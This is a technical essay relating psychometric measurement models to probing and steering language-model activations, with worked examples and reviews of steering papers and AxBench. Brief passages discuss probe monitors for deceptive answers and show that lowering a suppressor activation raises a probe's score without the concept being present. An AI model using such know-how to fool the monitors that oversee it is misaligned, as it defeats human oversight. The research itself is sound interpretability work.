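The usual example is socioeconomic status, with income and education among its indicators. People have high status because they are wealthy or well educated, rather than the reverse. Bollen and Bauldry give exposure to stress as another example. Divorce, a new job and a move to a new home are more plausibly causes of stress than symptoms of it.

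The term ζ stands for causes of the construct that the indicators leave out. If ζ is zero, the construct is just a weighted sum of its indicators, which Bollen and Bauldry treat as a separate case. They call an indicator causal if it affects something that exists apart from it, and composite if the researcher merely adds it to a total. When the researcher studies a new outcome, a causal indicator's weight should stay the same, apart from changes of scale and sampling error, because it describes an effect on the construct itself. A composite's weights can change with each outcome, since researchers may choose them to predict that outcome.

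### How the two models differ

| | Reflective | Formative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of causation | From construct to indicators | From indicators to construct |
| Correlation among indicators | Positive, if all loadings are positive | Of any size or sign |
| Effect of dropping one indicator | A less reliable measure of the same construct | A construct with a part missing |
| Error term | One for each indicator | One for the construct |
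| Effect of changing one indicator alone | The construct stays the same | The construct changes |

Edwards warns against using correlations among indicators to choose between the models. Indicators that barely correlate may be formative, or they may be badly written reflective ones. Formative indicators can also happen to show the correlations that a reflective model predicts. High correlations among formative indicators make the weights γ hard to estimate separately.

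Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) describe how dropping an indicator affects reflective and formative constructs. Removing one of several reflective items may make the measure less reliable, but it doesn't change what the items measure. Formative indicators define the construct, so removing education from socioeconomic status produces a different construct.

The error terms differ in meaning as well as position. In the reflective model, εᵢ includes measurement error, such as a respondent misremembering something. The formative model's ζ does not, so researchers who use that model assume they measured each indicator perfectly. Edwards considers this assumption unrealistic even for a variable as concrete as parental income.

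The last row of the table is the most direct test. Holding a thermometer over a candle raises the reading but doesn't warm the room, whereas a pay rise does raise a person's socioeconomic status, even if nothing else about them changes. Survey researchers usually have to run this test in their heads, which Bollen and Bauldry call a mental experiment. They recommend it because no statistical test can determine which way the causation runs. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that models with opposite causal directions can predict the same correlations. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence for one direction over the other.

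### Constructs with both causes and effects

Some constructs have indicators of both kinds. A multiple indicators, multiple causes model, or MIMIC model, combines the two equations:

η = γ·x + ζ and yⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ,

where the x's are causes of the construct and the y's are its effects.

Bollen and Bauldry illustrate it with five questions about health from the 1991 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Three ask whether people had an illness that required a doctor in the last year, a hospital stay or disability in the last year, and a hospital stay or disability in the years before that. The other two ask people to rate their health and their satisfaction with it. Bollen and Bauldry prefer to treat the three events as causes of perceived health and the two ratings as effects, because a hospital stay can plausibly make people feel less healthy. Most researchers would start by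 treating all five answers as effects. Bollen and Bauldry also include age, sex and race, which may affect perceived health but aren't part of what the term means. These variables enter the equation in the same way as the three events, so researchers need theory to tell them apart.

Without measuring effects of the construct, researchers cannot estimate the weights γ, however many causes they measure. In *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) explain that the same set of causes can combine in infinitely many ways, each producing a different construct. Several effects of one construct can identify it because it is the only thing they have in common. Rhemtulla and colleagues argue that once a researcher has good effect indicators, the causes add nothing to the measurement of the construct, though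 their influence on it may still be interesting.

Researchers who have no effect indicators sometimes use outcomes instead, which can change the construct without anyone noticing. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* describes a model in which income, education, occupational prestige and wealth cause status, and status causes depression and prosocial behaviour. To estimate the model, researchers represent status as whatever depression and prosocial behaviour have in common. If they used different outcomes, the same four indicators would receive different weights, and "status" would mean something different.

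### The dispute over formative measurement

Edwards had earlier considered formative measurement potentially viable, including in his paper with Bagozzi, but he concludes that researchers should abandon it, partly because a construct made of unlike parts is hard to interpret. If a survey asked a manager to give one rating for an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, most researchers would reject the question because nobody could tell what a rating of 3 referred to. Adding up three separate ratings produces the same ambiguity. He also objects to the claim that indicators cause the construct. The number a person writes on a form is only a report of their income, and it has no effect on their social position. If the construct is just the sum of its indicators, then they are parts of it rather than causes. His alternative is to treat income and education as constructs in their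 own right, give each its own reflective indicators, and let those constructs influence status.

*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of these indicators, including that they are causes rather than measures and that they assume error-free data. Bollen and Diamantopoulos argue that critics often confuse causal indicators with composites, use circular reasoning, or treat problems common to all indicators as specific to formative ones. They acknowledge in their subtitle that this was a minority view, and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* lists them among the few exceptions to a general rejection of formative measurement.

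VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, doubts both models because each reduces a complicated reality to a single number η. His main example is social integration, which researchers often score by adding up religious attendance, membership of community groups, number of close friends and marital status. In a study of 76,362 nurses, those in the top quarter on this index had a 21% lower rate of new coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. But when the researchers examined the four indicators separately, only religious attendance was associated with heart disease. If the indicators affected health only through a single quantity, every indicator with a weight in that quantity should have been associated with heart disease. VanderWeele notes that these associations may not be causal, but they are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

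Reflective scales can fail in a similar way. Four of the five items on a widely used life satisfaction scale are associated with mortality, but the fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives over, has almost no association. VanderWeele also proposes a stricter test. If the indicators are effects of one construct, an experiment that changes it should shift them in proportion to their loadings.

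On his account, many features of the world produce the indicators, and researchers then combine the indicators into a measure. Every measure is therefore reflective in one respect and formative in another. Similarly, in a neural network, a probe combines activations into a score, and the activations come from a text with many properties besides the labeled one.

### A hidden state between input and output

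In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use psychometrics to question the personality and intelligence scores that language models get on human tests. Their indicators are the models' answers, not their activations. Applying reflective and formative measurement models to hidden states rests on analogy rather than on an established literature.

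Suppose a prompt may or may not contain toxic language, and let c be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The network turns the prompt into a hidden state h, from which later layers produce a reply with some degree of hostility, b. As a rough linear description,

h = λc + ε and b = γ·h + ζ.

Here ε stands for everything else that affects the hidden state, and ζ stands for influences on the reply that don't pass through that state, such as activations at other token positions.

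A researcher can actually carry out the mental experiment by overwriting one activation. This doesn't change the prompt, so the activation is a reflective indicator of toxicity in the prompt. If the reply becomes more hostile, the activation is also a formative indicator of hostility in the reply. It can have both roles because it lies between two constructs, whereas in a MIMIC model both kinds of indicator belong to a single construct.

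Everyday names for concepts make the two constructs easy to confuse. "Truthfulness" can mean that the statement in the prompt is true or that the model's answer is. A probe trained on true and false statements detects whether the prompt's statement is true, while a developer who steers for truthfulness wants to change the answer. Similarly, the harmfulness of a request is different from the model's refusal, though the two usually occur together.

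A monitor for something in the input relies on the link from c to h. It works as long as the concept leaves the same trace in the texts the monitor will encounter as in its training texts. Psychometricians formalize this condition as measurement invariance, which requires an indicator to have the same distribution at a given level of the construct in every group of people. An intervention relies instead on the link from h to b.

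Some monitors try to predict what the model is about to do, such as give a deceptive answer. The activations then come before the construct and may help cause it, but a probe can predict the behavior even if they don't.

Edwards' objection to the causal claim is much weaker for activations than for survey answers. He describes survey scores as inert traces of something that has already happened. But the activation a researcher records is also the next layer's input, so changing it changes what that layer computes. Edwards and Bagozzi list four conditions for calling a relation causal: the cause and effect are distinct, they vary together, the cause comes first, and no rival explanation accounts for the association. The last is often the hardest to meet in surveys. In a network, the order of the layers determines which comes first, and a researcher can rule out an earlier common cause of the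 activation and the reply by setting the activation directly.

His objection to combining unlike parts does apply to hidden states. "Hostility" may include insults, threats and a cold tone, and different activations may influence each.

A MIMIC model would describe the network better if it computed some quantity partway through, such as a decision to refuse. Activations in earlier layers would be causes of the decision, while some later activations and the wording of the reply would be effects. A probe could detect the decision from either its causes or its effects. Pushing the earlier activations could change the decision, but pushing a later one would change the reply only if the rest of the network used that activation.

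### Loadings, score weights and causal weights

The two equations contain the vectors λ and γ. Estimating a construct from its indicators requires another vector, the score weights.

| Vector | Name in psychometrics | Counterpart for hidden states | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Loadings | Pattern, or mean difference | How the indicators shift when the construct changes |
| Σ⁻¹λ | Score weights | Filter, or detection direction | How to combine the indicators to estimate the construct |
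| γ | Causal weights | Gradient of a behaviour | How the outcome responds when an indicator changes |

When the construct is a yes-or-no label, each loading equals the mean difference exactly. Sühr and colleagues define a loading as the covariance of the indicator with the construct, divided by the variance of the construct. If a share p of the texts has the concept, the covariance of activation hᵢ with the label is p(1 − p)Δμᵢ, where Δμᵢ is the mean difference for that activation. The variance of the label is p(1 − p), so the loading is Δμᵢ.

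Score weights match the filter just as closely. Psychologists often need a score for each person, for example to select job applicants, but the reflective model doesn't determine one. Each indicator has its own error term, so there are always more unknowns than observed scores (Beauducel, Leue and Hilger, 2016, *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators*). In 1935, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed estimating the construct by regression. For a single standardised construct, the weights are Σ⁻¹λ, where Σ is the covariance of the indicators across everyone. This vector has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant, which uses the covariance within each class instead. Pooling the classes changes only the vector's length.

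Beauducel and colleagues point out that the estimate has the form β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ, which is the equation of a formative model without an error term. Psychologists who start with reflective indicators therefore treat them as formative when they calculate a score, even if they simply add up the items with equal weights, as many do.

Probing and steering can each combine the reflective and formative models. A probe's inputs may be reflective indicators, but its score is a composite that the probe forms from them. Steering with the mean difference takes a vector that describes an effect of the concept and adds it to the hidden state as a cause.

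The two linear equations show when this should work. A push v changes the behaviour b by γ·v, so adding the mean difference changes it by

γ·λ = γ₁λ₁ + γ₂λ₂ + … + γₙλₙ.

In path analysis, the branch of statistics behind these models, this sum is the indirect effect of c on b, the part that passes through h. Each term is the concept's effect on one activation multiplied by that activation's effect on the behaviour. If the mean difference reflects only the concept and the later layers are roughly linear, adding that difference to a state without the concept should have the same average effect on the reply as the concept has through that hidden state.

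That need not be the largest effect available. If λ = (2, 1, 0) and γ = (1, −1, 3), the concept changes the behaviour by 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. A push of length 1 along λ changes it by 0.45, while a push of the same length along γ changes it by 3.32, over seven times as much. Most of the push along γ goes into the third activation, which the concept does not affect, so the behaviour would change strongly but not in the way the concept ordinarily changes it. λ is the better direction for a researcher who wants to know how the model responds to toxic prompts, while γ is better if the only aim is to change b.

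If the noise in the three activations were independent and had equal variance, the filter would point along λ too, and both would still be far from γ.

### One label, many versions

VanderWeele's doubts about single-number constructs apply to concept labels as well. A label such as "toxic" covers many kinds of text. He interprets the effects of such broad categories with a theory that epidemiologists developed for treatments that come in several versions. Leaving out the other variables that a study would adjust for, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the label is

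Σₖ E[bₖ] × (P(k | c = 1) − P(k | c = 0)),

where k runs over the versions and E[bₖ] is the average outcome if every text were of version k. (The Σ here is a sum, not a covariance.) The formula describes a hypothetical experiment that assigns versions in the proportions in which they occur in the data. The answer can be valid for that mixture without being valid for any version by itself.

The mean difference is a mixture of the same kind. Suppose insults shift a hidden state by (2, 0) and threats shift it by (0, 2). In a dataset where 90% of the toxic texts are insults and the rest are threats, the mean difference is (1.8, 0.2). In a dataset with equal numbers of each, it is (1, 1). Suppose also that the behaviour depends only on the second activation, with γ = (0, 1). Adding the first dataset's mean difference changes the behaviour by 0.2, and adding the second dataset's changes it by 1.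 The network is the same in both cases, so the fivefold gap comes entirely from the choice of texts.

These shifts would also fail VanderWeele's test for a single construct, because insults and threats change the two activations in different proportions. A probe might still detect both. If the noise is independent and has equal variance, projecting onto the direction (1, 1) gives insults and threats the same average score, well above that of harmless texts. So a label can be good enough for a monitor even if no single quantity in the network corresponds to it.

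### Suppressor variables

In the simplest reflective model, where the errors are independent with variances ψᵢ, the score weights Σ⁻¹λ are proportional to λᵢ/ψᵢ. Each weight therefore has the same sign as its loading, and an indicator unrelated to the construct, which has a loading of zero, gets no weight. For standardised indicators with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the error variances are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.84, which gives weights in the ratio 2.22 : 0.94 : 0.48, so the best indicator has twice the loading of the worst but nearly five times the weight.

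Correlated errors remove this guarantee. Suppose a written exam for mechanics depends equally on mechanical skill and reading ability, and the two are unrelated. Exam scores correlate with mechanical skill at 0.71. Scores on a separate reading test don't correlate with mechanical skill, but subtracting them from the exam scores leaves a perfect measure of that skill. Statisticians call the reading test a suppressor variable because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another predictor. The activation h₂ in the earlier two-number example, which had no link to the concept but received as much weight as h₁, is also a suppressor.

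A candidate who deliberately did badly on the reading test would get a higher estimate of mechanical skill without becoming a better mechanic. Similarly, lowering h₂ raises the probe's score without adding any of the concept to the prompt.

What happens to the model's reply is a separate question, because the later layers may subtract h₂ as well. Neither the loading nor the score weight of an activation determines its causal weight:

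| Loading λᵢ | Score weight | Causal weight γᵢ | Role of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not 0 | Not 0 | 0 | Helps to detect the concept but doesn't affect the behaviour |
| 0 | Not 0 | 0 | Suppressor in the probe, with no effect on the behaviour |
| 0 | Not 0 | Not 0 | Suppressor in the probe that also affects the behaviour |
| 0 | 0 | Not 0 | Affects the behaviour but carries no linear information about the concept |

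Pushing along the filter moves activations of the first three kinds but changes the behaviour only through the third. Pushing along the mean difference moves only the first kind, so it would not change the behaviour of a network with just these four kinds. A real hidden state would also contain activations for which all three numbers are nonzero, and those make steering with the mean difference possible.

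### Where the analogy strains

Psychologists write each questionnaire item to have its own meaning, and they can drop an item that turns out to be poorly worded. Each number in a hidden state, by contrast, usually helps represent many concepts, and nobody chose any of these numbers to measure toxicity. The closest equivalent to dropping an item is ablation, but the direction it removes generally involves every number in the hidden state.

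The choice of coordinates is also partly arbitrary, and Yao and colleagues showed that it affects steering vectors and probes differently. Loadings transform like steering vectors, and score weights and causal weights transform like probes, so an activation can be a suppressor in one set of coordinates and not in another. If the two-number example used h₁ − h₂ and h₂ as its coordinates, the loadings would still be (2, 0), but the filter would become (1, 0), leaving no suppressor. The table of roles therefore describes activations in a given set of coordinates, not permanent parts of the network. The product γ·λ, however, has the same value in all coordinates, as it must if it is the effect of a particular push on a particular behaviour.

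The error terms also have a different meaning. In psychometrics, ε partly represents measurement error, and researchers can reduce its influence by asking more questions. A hidden state has no measurement error, so its ε consists of information about the text, such as topic, grammar and tone, that later layers may need.

The main difficulty is that γ depends on the behaviour the researcher chooses. For refusal, the researcher could measure the probability that the reply begins with an apology or the probability that it contains the harmful instructions. Each probability has its own gradient, which can also vary between prompts. Socioeconomic status has a similar problem, since its indicators received different weights for different outcomes.

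Bollen and Bauldry's distinction between causal and composite indicators suggests how to interpret such differences. If the hidden state influenced both behaviours only through a single internal quantity called refusal, the two gradients would be proportional, like (1, 3) and (2, 6). Gradients such as (1, 3) and (2, −1) would rule that out. "Refusal" would then name a group of behaviours rather than one quantity inside the network, and pushing the hidden state to increase one behaviour might leave another unchanged or reduce it. A researcher looking for a steering direction therefore has to specify which outputs should change and which should not.

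## How the model's outputs determine what a push does

A researcher who has decided which outputs to change still needs to know how the network turns a hidden state into outputs. At the last layer of a language model, this step has a simple formula. The model has an output vector uₖ for every token k in its vocabulary, and it gives the next token the probabilities

P(k) = exp(h·uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(h·uⱼ),

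where h is the final hidden state and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the softmax function. A push on h affects the output only by changing these dot products, so researchers can measure its cost by how far the probabilities move, instead of by its length or by how unusual the new hidden state is.

### The causal inner product

The softmax's normalizing sum cancels when two tokens are compared, so the log odds of "queen" over "king" are the dot product of h with the difference between their output vectors. That difference is therefore an exact probe for which of the two words is more likely to come next. If "woman" minus "man" and similar differences point the same way, a single direction m measures gender for all of those pairs. Park and colleagues, who distinguished the measurement and intervention senses of linear representation, suggest that such a direction is an ideal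 probe. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could learn that correlation, but m is computed only from the output vectors.

Changing gender alone takes a different vector, p. It must satisfy p·m > 0, so that female words become more likely relative to male ones, and p·n = 0 for the measurement direction n of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Language is such a concept, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language.

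Suppose these four words are the whole vocabulary and have the output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The measurement direction is then (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. These match the reading directions in the earlier example of overlapping features, so a push of (1, 0) changes both concepts, while a push of (1, −1) changes only gender.

Finding p this way requires the measurement directions of all the other concepts, which nobody has. Park and colleagues get around this by assuming that, in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any concept that can vary independently of it. They then use

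p = C⁻¹m,

where C is the covariance of the output vectors, counting every word equally. In the example, C = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], so C⁻¹m = (4, −4), which is parallel to (1, −1).

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Park and colleagues call it causal if concepts that can vary independently are at right angles under it, and they prove that any such inner product converts measurement vectors into intervention vectors. Training does not determine a unique causal inner product. Even with their assumption, a hidden state of d numbers leaves d numbers in the rule undetermined, and C⁻¹ is a convenient choice. Under it, most pairs among 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B were nearly orthogonal, apart from related ones such as verb forms. Adding the gender vector raised the log odds of "queen" over "king" without changing those of "King" over "king".

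Even if those odds stay constant, both "king" and "King" can become less likely when a third word becomes more likely.

### The expected output vector

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore measure the change in the whole distribution. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)),

which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives low probability to tokens that are likely under P. Here P is the distribution before the push and Q the distribution after it.

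Their method relies on a second way to describe a prediction. The dual map replaces the hidden state with the expected output vector,

φ(h) = Σₖ P(k)uₖ.

φ(h) is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. If every direction in h affects the output, h and φ(h) carry the same information, but moving in a straight line in one space leads to different predictions than moving in a straight line in the other.

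Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79, "the" 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.01, and a second prompt swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin". The midpoint between the two expected output vectors averages the probabilities, giving 0.40 for each city and 0.20 for "the". At the midpoint between the two hidden states, each probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the two originals. The probability of "the" rises to 0.53 and each city gets 0.24, because this midpoint favours words that are reasonably likely after both prompts. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in an image model, where the midpoint between the hidden states for "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog.

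### Dual steering

The usual way to steer with a probe is to add its weight vector w to h. Park and colleagues object that this mixes two kinds of object. A probe acts on a hidden state to produce a score, as an output vector does, so it belongs in the same space as φ(h). They propose adding it there:

φ(hₜ) = φ(h₀) + tw.

In their notation, this is φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ. They call the method dual steering. The effect of adding w to h depends on the choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues pointed out. Dual steering avoids this problem because a change of coordinates transforms w and φ(h) in the same way.

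Many hidden states can have the same probe score c. Park and colleagues prove that if one of them minimises the KL divergence from the original predictions, it lies on the dual steering path. In their proof, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to h is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At the minimum, no small move that keeps the score at c can reduce the divergence, so the gradient has no component along any such move and must be parallel to w.

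The second part of the theorem concerns side effects. Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens, such as "friend". They assume that each pair's probability is split between its two members in the same ratio, so a prompt that makes "mother" twice as likely as "father" also makes "aunt" twice as likely as "uncle". The KL divergence is then the sum of two terms. One is the change in the split, weighted by the original probability of all the pairs together. The other is the off-target change, which is the change in the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral token. If the probe is exact, all states with the same score have the same split, so minimising the KL divergence among them also minimises the off-target change.

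For a small push δ, the expected output vector changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current predictions. Setting Hδ equal to εw, a small step along the probe, gives

δ = εH⁻¹w.

The causal inner product gives a push of the same form, but C weights all words equally, whereas H weights them by their current probabilities. The best direction therefore depends on the prompt and changes during the push.

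### A vocabulary of three words

Take the prompt "He is my" and a vocabulary of "father", "mother" and "friend", with output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The exact probe for "mother" over "father" is w = (1, 0), and the expected output vector is (0.5, 0.25). The covariance and its inverse are

H = [[0.25, 0.125], [0.125, 0.1875]] and H⁻¹ = [[6, −4], [−4, 8]],

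so H⁻¹w = (6, −4), which is parallel to (3, −2).

A plain push of (0.1, 0) and a dual step of (0.1, −0.067) both raise the log odds of "mother" over "father" by 0.1. With the plain push, "father" loses 2.5 percentage points, and "mother" and "friend" gain 1.25 each. With the dual step, "father" loses 1.7 points and "mother" gains all of them.

The difference is larger for a push that changes the odds of "mother" over "father" from 1:2 to 4:1:

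| Push | Displacement of h | Father | Mother | Friend | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Plain, along w | (2.08, 0) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Causal inner product, along C⁻¹w | (2.08, −1.04) | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Dual steering | (2.08, −0.88) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

All three pushes produce the same probe score. The plain push cannot make "mother" more likely than "friend", however strong it is, because both output vectors have the same dot product with w. Dual steering moves the expected output vector from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.85, 0.25). The second number, the probability of "friend", stays constant, so the entire KL divergence of 0.38 comes from the intended change. The direction of the best small step changes from (3, −2) at the start to (5, −1) at the end, so no single steering vector reproduces dual steering for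 every prompt.

The causal inner product does almost as well here, but the probability of "friend" falls slightly because the inner product treats the three words as equally likely.

### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

The small-step formula fails when a model is very confident. If "father" and "uncle" are the only likely words, H contains no variation in gender, and no small push moves φ(h) along a gender probe. Park and colleagues add 0.005 to each diagonal entry of H before solving for the step. The first steps then tend to spread probability over more words until the concept begins to vary. The researchers compute H from the 20,000 most likely tokens, out of about 262,000, to keep the calculation manageable.

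The experiments tested the method on the language model Gemma-3-4B with four concepts, which were changing a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and changing English to French. The final hidden states came from the first 256 tokens of each of 10,000 web text passages. The directions were built and tested using only states whose three most likely next tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. Other experiments used MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, so its softmax runs over pictures instead of words. Its concepts included dog to cat and carrot to broccoli.

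Each push continued until the probability of the target concept reached 0.9999. Both adding the direction to h (the plain push) and dual steering reached this level, but dual steering generally preserved the off-target predictions better. In one example, a text about what it costs taxpayers "to build and" had "maintain" and "operate" among its likely next words. Dual steering transferred their probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while the plain push gave much of it to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. In MetaCLIP-2, the plain push from cat to dog temporarily made a picture containing both animals the top result.

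The plain push did better when Park and colleagues used the usual steering vector, the difference between mean hidden states. For several concepts, it kept the off-target KL divergence low, although the ranking of off-target words could still shift considerably. The objection about mixing two kinds of object does not apply here, because a difference between hidden states is already a displacement. It can still have side effects, because it is calculated without using the output vectors.

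Their theorem also assumes that the concept has the same probability in all hidden states with the same probe score, including states far from any that text produces. Their probe did not meet this assumption, since dual steering usually produced a lower concept probability in the experiments than real text with the same score. A team that judged its steering by the probe would therefore overestimate how much the output had changed.

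### Earlier layers

The theorem covers only states that feed directly into a softmax, while most steering takes place in earlier layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the cost to those layers using the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how each number in the final hidden state responds to a small change in each number of the earlier one. A small push δ at the earlier layer then changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about

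½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The causal weights for the final probe's score are its gradient with respect to the earlier hidden state, g = Jᵀw. The push that raises the score by a given amount while changing the model's predictions least is parallel to G⁻¹g. The directions g and G⁻¹g can be far apart. Their median cosine similarity was only 0.13 at layer 3 of GPT-2 small, though it was 0.87 at the deepest layer tested in Qwen3-8B.

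Wang and colleagues compared steering methods on three verb concepts at equal concept change, much as Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at a fixed side effect. The table gives the median off-target KL divergence of two alternatives relative to their own method:

| Direction | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Causal weights, without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

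The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, where G had to be approximated. At the deepest layers tested in these models, the new method's advantage over the causal weights was no longer statistically significant. The mean difference had a smaller side effect than the new method in about 30% of comparisons, but each comparison includes only cases in which both methods reached the target, and the mean difference often failed to reach it. In layer 3 of GPT-2 small, for example, it reached 67% of targets, compared with 100% for the new method.

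Steering at earlier layers requires the Jacobian. When Wang and colleagues left it out and applied the output covariance H directly to those layers, steering reached only 22–37% of targets in Llama-3-8B and 13–20% in Qwen3-8B.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few directions account for most of the change in predictions. In GPT-2 small, the median effective rank of G, a measure of how many directions matter, was only 2–17% of the hidden size, depending on the layer. A steering vector can therefore differ greatly from the optimal one and work almost as well if the difference lies along directions that barely affect the output, so they call cosine similarity to the optimal direction the wrong diagnostic.

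### Different vectors with the same effect

If some directions do not affect the output, behaviour alone cannot determine which steering vector is the right one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument formally. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. For a small push v, the change in the model's outputs is approximately Jv, where J now stands for the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output scores. Any vector v₀ in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, can be added to v without changing the result:

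J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

One nonzero v₀ is enough to produce infinitely many equivalent steering vectors, because every multiple of it also works.

Suppose the later layers don't use the third number in a hidden state. The steering vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7) then have the same effect on the model's outputs, although they are 72 degrees apart. A probe that reads only the third number has a cosine similarity of 0 with the first vector and 0.95 with the second. The cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector can therefore depend on a component that doesn't affect the outputs.

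Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding prompts won't solve the problem if all the prompts test the same small set of output directions. They take the effective rank of the Jacobian to be 57 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But for v₀ to leave the outputs unchanged on every prompt, it must lie in the null space for every prompt. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small one context at a time, so their results don't show how many directions have no effect in any context. The proof also relies on the linear approximation, so the Jacobian may miss some effects of a large push.

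Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the practical consequence on instruction-tuned versions of the two models. For each of three traits (formality, politeness and humour), they computed a mean-difference vector from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to it, kept the total length about the same, and generated ten replies to each of 100 new prompts. Across ten random vectors, the average difference in trait scores was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

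The random vectors by themselves scored 96–101% as high as the mean difference, which weakens this evidence. The null-space argument does not predict this result, because a vector that has no effect on the output can be added to a steering vector harmlessly but cannot replace it. The most likely explanation is that steering barely changed the scores, or that the scoring was too crude to detect the change, since it relied on lists of marker words, sentence length and other features of style. The experiments also did not estimate the null space directly. The argument for non-identifiability therefore rests mainly on the algebra and on the low effective rank that Wang and colleagues measured.

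If steering a model by adding a vector makes it more polite, some part of that vector affects politeness. The rest may have no effect, so the whole vector need not be the direction along which the model represents politeness.

### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of assumption under which a steering vector could be unique, apart from its length:

- **Independence.** The hidden state is a linear mixture of traits that vary independently and do not follow a bell curve, so a standard statistical method can separate them.
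- **Sparsity.** The true vector has only a few nonzero entries, which rules out most alternatives.
- **Several environments.** Misleading correlations change between prompts, models or layers, while the trait's own effect stays the same.
- **Consistency across layers.** A known rule relates the vector at one layer to the vector at the next.

They leave a full test of these conditions to future work.

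Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove uniqueness for a method trained on pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. For example, descriptions of a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame differ in three concepts but share the shape and the object. The method represents the difference between the two texts' final hidden states with as few concept changes as possible.

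The proof requires that the hidden state is a linear function of the concepts and that the concepts that vary have linearly independent directions. The pairs must also be diverse enough that no two concepts always change together. Under these conditions, and with enough data, any solution that reconstructs every difference and is as sparse as the true concept changes must recover the true directions, up to their order and scale. Any other mixture of the directions would need more changes on average to explain the same pairs.

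Joshi and colleagues' proof succeeds because it uses differences in hidden states between texts, whereas Venkatesh and Kurapath study which vectors produce the same outputs. The direction Joshi and colleagues recover is the pattern, which is not necessarily the push that changes the output with the smallest side effect.

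## Direct comparisons of probing and steering in language models

To find out how much steering performance they lose by reusing a probe, researchers have to score the same directions on both detection and steering. Sadeghi and Becker cite two early comparisons, one by Li and colleagues, who introduced inference-time intervention in 2023, and one by Marks and Tegmark in *The Geometry of Truth*. Both compared a trained probe with the mean difference and found that the mean difference could steer better.

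### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *AXBENCH*. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that express it. The Gemma model wrote another 72 without being asked for the concept, and these served as negative examples. The detection test also contains harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

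A text's detection score is the highest score of any of its tokens. For steering, the researchers added each vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

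| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe are statistically indistinguishable as detectors, but the mean difference's steering score is more than twice the probe's. Neither steers well, and asking for the concept in the prompt works far better than both. Choosing autoencoder features by their AUROC raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157.

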